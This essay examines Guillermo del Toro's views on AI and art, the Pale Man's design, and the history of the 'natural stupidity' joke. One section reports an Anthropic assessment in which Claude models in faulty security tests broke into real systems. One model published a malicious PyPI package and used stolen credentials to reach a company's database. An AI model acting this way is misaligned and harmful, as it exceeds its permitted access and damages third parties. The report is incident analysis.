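Avary's story mainly shows that investors like the word "AI". The A.V. Club wonders whether he simply recognized a useful marketing term. Joe Russo, who co-directed *Avengers: Endgame*, made a more general case in 2023, arguing that AI would help new artists who have few resources. Landymore (2026) adds in *Three Years Ago Today, "Avengers" Director Joe Russo Predicted There Would Be* that Russo sits on the boards of several AI companies. Patton (2026) reported in *The Company Behind AI Film 'Hell Grind' Wants to Teach You How* that by August 2026 anyone could get the prompts behind feature-length AI films for free.

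Del Toro himself started out with few resources. According to the BFI, he couldn't find makeup-effects artists in Mexico, so he studied with the American makeup artist Dick Smith and spent more than a decade designing makeup effects. He told the Reddit users that artists who rely on AI lose this kind of apprenticeship. He may be right, but many people can't spare a decade. Avoiding AI can also be expensive. *Guillermo del Toro rules out AI for Pan's Labyrinth 3D re-release* reports that he chose older, more expensive techniques for the 3D version. If risk is the measure of art, a beginner who puts her savings into an AI film risks more than a director spending Netflix's money.

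### The Pale Man

Del Toro's best reply is an example he gave in the Reddit session, the Pale Man from *Pan's Labyrinth*. This monster sits motionless at the head of a banquet table with his eyeballs on a plate in front of him. When Ofelia, the young heroine, eats some of the food, he pushes the eyeballs into his palms and holds his hands up to his head to see her.

Del Toro's team first sculpted the Pale Man, a creature in *Pan's Labyrinth*, as an old man with a face. According to Cartoon Brew, del Toro then saw a photograph of a manta ray and, at another time, the poster for the horror film *Phantasm*. He told the team to remove the face, then suggested putting the eyes on the hands. He says this happened because he had spent a month or two living with the idea of the creature.

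If del Toro had had an image generator when his design was still only an old man, he could have looked at a hundred old men within an hour. Some would probably have been excellent, and he might have picked one before he saw the manta ray. This is what he means when he says that AI can get you "to the middle really fast". More and better pictures of old men would not have helped, because the breakthrough was the decision to stop trying to design a face. The scene depends on that decision, since the Pale Man would be an ogre at a table if his eyes were in his head, and Ofelia can think she is safe because they are on a plate.

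The example doesn't support all of del Toro's conclusions. He told the Reddit users that AI makes permutations of things people have already done, whereas creation means "things that have never been done". But the Japanese artist Toriyama Sekien drew a ghostly blind man with eyes in his palms in 1776. Del Toro's own sources were a photograph and a poster, and the BFI adds a third, the stigmata of his Catholic upbringing. As in *Pinocchio*, he was combining existing things, which he calls alchemy. A generator might well have put eyes on a pair of hands in one of a thousand pictures, but somebody would still have had to notice that the story needed that one. Del Toro was ready to notice because he had been thinking about the creature for weeks.

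In this story, effort is a means to better art and no longer the measure of it. The months mattered because they led to a better monster, which would have been just as good if he had thought of the eyes on the first afternoon. This makes his claim easier to test than anything he has said about pain or the soul, because one could study whether artists who use generators settle for worse ideas, and sooner. One director's memory of a success twenty years ago isn't enough to settle this, especially since people tend to forget the months of brooding that led nowhere. The software doesn't force anyone to hurry, either. A designer could generate a hundred old men on Monday, dislike them all and still be thinking about the creature when the idea of the manta ray came. Del Toro assumes that most people with a hundred finished pictures in front of them would pick one instead of continuing to look for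 a better idea.

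## Why he feared natural stupidity more than artificial intelligence

When a designer settles for one of a hundred generated old men, the designer has made a bad decision. Del Toro's remark about natural stupidity likewise puts the blame for AI in general on people. He has never explained the remark at length, and he seems to have had different people in mind each of the three times he used it in 2023.

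### The three versions of 2023

When del Toro spoke about stupidity at Annecy in June, he meant the people who run studios. He said that when people tell him they are scared of AI, he tells them to fear stupidity instead, because "every intelligence is artificial" and stupidity is "100 percent natural, organic". GeekTyrant reports that he then mocked the way studios talk, saying that anyone who calls stories "content" or says "pipeline" is "using sewage language". Animators also say "pipeline", for the order in which departments work on a shot. Nerdbot adds that he told the students to fight a system "geared toward grinding out shit and destroying your art". Euronews reads the remark as a warning against corporate stupidity, which seems right.

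Nerdbot also prints "stability" instead of "stupidity", which is doubtful. Neither of the later versions contains anything like a warning against stable, formulaic studios, though one would have suited the talk.

Many of his complaints that day had nothing to do with AI. According to Cartoon Brew, he attacked the "emoji-style" behavior of characters in studio animation and said that his own boring family had no one-liners. Those films are good evidence for his view, because they show that studios could turn out formulaic work with human artists and no image generators.

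Taken literally, "every intelligence is artificial" is false because human intelligence evolved. He may have meant that people have to acquire intelligence through schooling and practice, while stupidity takes no effort. The line also lets him grant that AI is intelligent without conceding that more intelligence would bring it closer to making art, which he thinks comes from the soul.

In Portland ten days later, he talked more about studios, which had recently turned down five of his projects, according to The News International. When one company passed on *The Buried Giant*, the stop-motion film he is planning from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel, he wrote back that it would be easier to make the film than to argue. But he made the stupidity remark while talking about courage, and he didn't say who was stupid. He said that fearless people inspire him at a time when others talk about how dire everything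 is and are afraid of AI. He was telling the young artists he praised not to let fear of AI put them off, though he didn't promise that all would be well. Far Out quotes him calling himself "enthusiastic but sceptical".

In Toronto that September, del Toro was scornful of people who wanted films made by AI. He said they could have them, because he didn't care about people who want something bad quickly. Film Stories places the line "It's just a tool, right?" between his remark about stupidity and this dismissal.

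Del Toro may have been calling AI a tool or, as in Rajput's account, only Miyazaki's digital aids. If he meant only the aids, he was distinguishing Miyazaki's computers from AI. If he meant AI too, he was grouping it with those computers, and it is hard to see why a person couldn't make art with AI as Miyazaki does with them. He was hardly endorsing AI in either case, since he made his jibe about printing the *Mona Lisa* soon afterwards. If he did call AI a tool, he probably meant that it does nothing until somebody uses it, which is close to his remark about natural stupidity.

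### An old joke

The contrast between artificial intelligence and natural stupidity predates del Toro. People often credit it to Amos Tversky, the Israeli psychologist who studied irrational mistakes with Daniel Kahneman. The usual source is Michael Lewis's *The Undoing Project* (2016), a book about the two men's friendship. The blog Barbarikon (2017) quotes Tversky from it: "My colleagues, they study artificial intelligence; me, I study natural stupidity." The Economist's review of the book, *Thinking about thinking*, has a shorter version, "We study natural stupidity". Tversky may have made the joke more than once, or one version may be a paraphrase. He died in 1996, twenty years before the book came out, so Lewis probably relied on other people's memories or older accounts.

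Tversky very likely made the joke, but he may not have been the first. The pairing was in print by 1976, when the AI researcher Drew McDermott published the paper *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*. McDermott wrote that his field had always been on the border of "crackpottery". Paine (2009) explains in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* that McDermott wanted his colleagues to stop repeating mistakes that came from sloppy thinking. One of his examples is a programmer who names part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then believes it understands something. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone was still impressed.

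Later versions are closer to a proverb. In Terry Pratchett's novel *Hogfather* (1996), a character says that real stupidity beats artificial intelligence every time. The web page *Artificial Intelligence Quotations* lists "Artificial intelligence is no match for natural stupidity" as anonymous. Del Toro could have picked up the joke almost anywhere, and there is no particular reason to think he got it from Tversky.

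Tversky and McDermott were talking about clever people. Some of the people Tversky and Kahneman tested were research psychologists, who trusted small samples far too much. McDermott was criticizing his own profession. In 2023, del Toro was talking about the stupidity of executives and impatient customers. That makes his version more satisfying to an audience of artists but less useful as a warning, because people who laugh at executives for saying "content" are unlikely to wonder about their own mistakes.

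### Studios that replace artists

Del Toro's serious point is that AI does harm through the people who commission and use it, so they are the ones to fear. This fits the 2023 dispute over Marvel's AI-made credits for *Secret Invasion*, in which critics were angry about a decision that people at a company had made.

The writers' union evidently thought, like del Toro, that the danger came from the employer. The agreement that ended the writers' strike that September let writers use AI if the company agreed, but barred studios from requiring them to use it or counting AI output as a writer's work. Studios also had to tell writers when they gave them AI-generated material.

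However, "stupidity" is often the wrong word for what employers do. The backers of *Sanxingdui* may look foolish after its flop, but a company that makes cheap AI microdramas may be making a sensible bet, and a studio that dismisses its illustrators because software is cheaper may be greedy without being stupid. If one studio cuts its costs this way and audiences don't object, a competitor that would prefer to keep its illustrators may decide it can't afford to. Artists could therefore lose their work even if everyone involved were intelligent and most of them regretted it.

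The software also increases the damage a bad decision can do. Executives were presumably no wiser in 2012 than in 2022, but in 2012 they couldn't get a new illustration without an illustrator. A reckless driver is more dangerous in a lorry than on a bicycle, and it makes sense to worry about both the driver and the lorry. Del Toro's remark instead treats stupidity and AI as competing fears.

GeekTyrant agreed with del Toro that stupidity was the thing to fear, then predicted that stupid people would replace real people with chatbots. This unintentionally showed the problem, because the fear was of stupid people who have AI.

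### Software that does what nobody asked

The remark fits less well when the software does something that neither its makers nor its users intended. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems. All four happened during security tests built by an outside partner, in which each model had to find secret information on a fictional target machine. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected.

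In the worst case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 needed an email address but had no phone number to sign up with. It searched unsuccessfully for cryptocurrency to buy one. It then found a free email service and used it to open an account at PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, where it published three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

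Del Toro's account fits the events quite well up to this point. People had told the software to carry out an attack and had left it with access to the internet. When Anthropic first disclosed three of the incidents in July, it similarly called them closer to operational failures. The models' written reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation, and Anthropic accepted that this was why they had attacked real targets.

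By September the company had changed its mind. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and altered the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

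Anthropic later ran several models in an imitation of the faulty exercise, which helps separate the human mistake from the model's behavior. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The faulty setup was the same for all the models, so it can't explain the difference. The gap is large, though Anthropic is unsure how well such tests predict real-world behavior. Anthropic also believes that none of the original incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. So the human mistake and the model's recklessness were both necessary, and fixing either might have prevented the worst of it.

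The incidents also make it harder to treat stupidity as purely natural. Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same results from the outside systems, but without the work that had led up to them. These copies were much more likely to recognize the systems as real. A person who badly wants to finish a job can misread warnings in much the same way, and Tversky would probably have found it interesting. (Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or had tried to hide what they did.)

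Someone who agrees with del Toro can reply that people made all the choices that mattered. They built the models, decided to test them on cyberattacks, and ran them without the safeguards of released versions, as is standard in such tests. This is true, and it is a good reason to hold a company responsible for what its software does. But it is too broad a guide to what to fear, because people's choices lie behind every technology, and explaining a failure also requires examining the technology itself.

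The reply also stretches the word "stupidity" again. Anthropic's tests before release had not indicated misbehavior this severe, and the company couldn't find a single cause when it searched the training. Cleverer managers would have had the same problem, because nobody yet knows how to predict reliably what these models will do, but they could still have decided to go more slowly until somebody did. The reply is strongest on this point, because how fast to build something you don't understand is a question of human judgment.

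Del Toro was speaking to animators and film audiences about art and the people who pay for it, so it would be unfair to fault him for leaving out software that breaks into companies. Anyone who quotes his line as an answer to that problem is misapplying it.

### *Frankenstein* and after

Reporters asked del Toro about AI again in 2025 because his new film, *Frankenstein*, was about a man who builds something and loses control of it. At a press conference for the film in Venice on 30 August, he repeated that he feared natural stupidity, which he now called "much more abundant". Tuoi Tre News' *Del Toro's 'Frankenstein' shuns horror for humanity at Venice* (2025) reports that he had not been thinking about AI when he wrote the script. According to the Indian news agency PTI, he said the film was not "intended as a metaphor for that" and was about imperfect characters and their right to remain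 imperfect.

Two months later he told NPR that he had wanted the arrogance of Victor Frankenstein, the scientist, to be "similar in some ways to the tech bros". Victor is "kind of blind", he said, and creates something without considering the consequences. This is compatible with what he said in Venice, since he was comparing Victor to the people who build AI, not the creature to AI. The creature could hardly stand for AI in this film, because audiences are meant to pity him. As NPR's introduction to the interview notes, del Toro tells the last part of the story from the creature's point of view, and he has thought of Frankenstein's creature as his "personal messiah" since he was seven.

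The comparison with Victor describes much more accurately than "stupidity" a company that releases something it can't predict, because Victor is brilliant but doesn't think about what happens after he succeeds. Del Toro also told NPR that "we have to take a pause and consider where we're going". None of the 2023 versions included such advice, and at Annecy he had told people not to be afraid of any intelligence.

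He had also become firmer about not using AI in his own work, even if he had once called it just a tool. He told NPR that he had no interest in generative AI and hoped that wouldn't change before he died. When someone emailed to ask his position on AI, he had replied, "I'd rather die." When he returned to Portland in November, he attacked AI "early and often", Willamette Week (2025) reported. The newspaper thought his concerns were warranted, but noted that nobody had mentioned whether Netflix wanted *Frankenstein* to be easy to follow for viewers who aren't paying attention, as it has reportedly asked of other productions. Such a demand would be a good example of what he had warned the students at Annecy about.

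In June 2026 del Toro spoke at a BFI America dinner, where Ted Sarandos, the co-chief executive of Netflix, introduced him. Sarandos is one of the people who commission work made with generative AI, and in July 2025 he had told investors that it helped finish a scene of a building collapsing in the series *El Eternauta* ten times faster than the usual methods would have. Ruimy reports that del Toro told the guests that "the pact between man and image is sacred" and called AI itself a form of "natural stupidity".

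If that report is accurate, del Toro had reversed his joke. In 2023 he had treated AI as a kind of intelligence and told people to fear natural stupidity instead, but now he was calling AI an example of that stupidity. However, Ruimy quotes only the words "natural stupidity" and paraphrases the rest of the sentence, which also mentions del Toro's criticism of the belief that machines can make art entirely by themselves. Del Toro may have been calling that belief stupid, in which case he was still blaming people, as he had been since Annecy.
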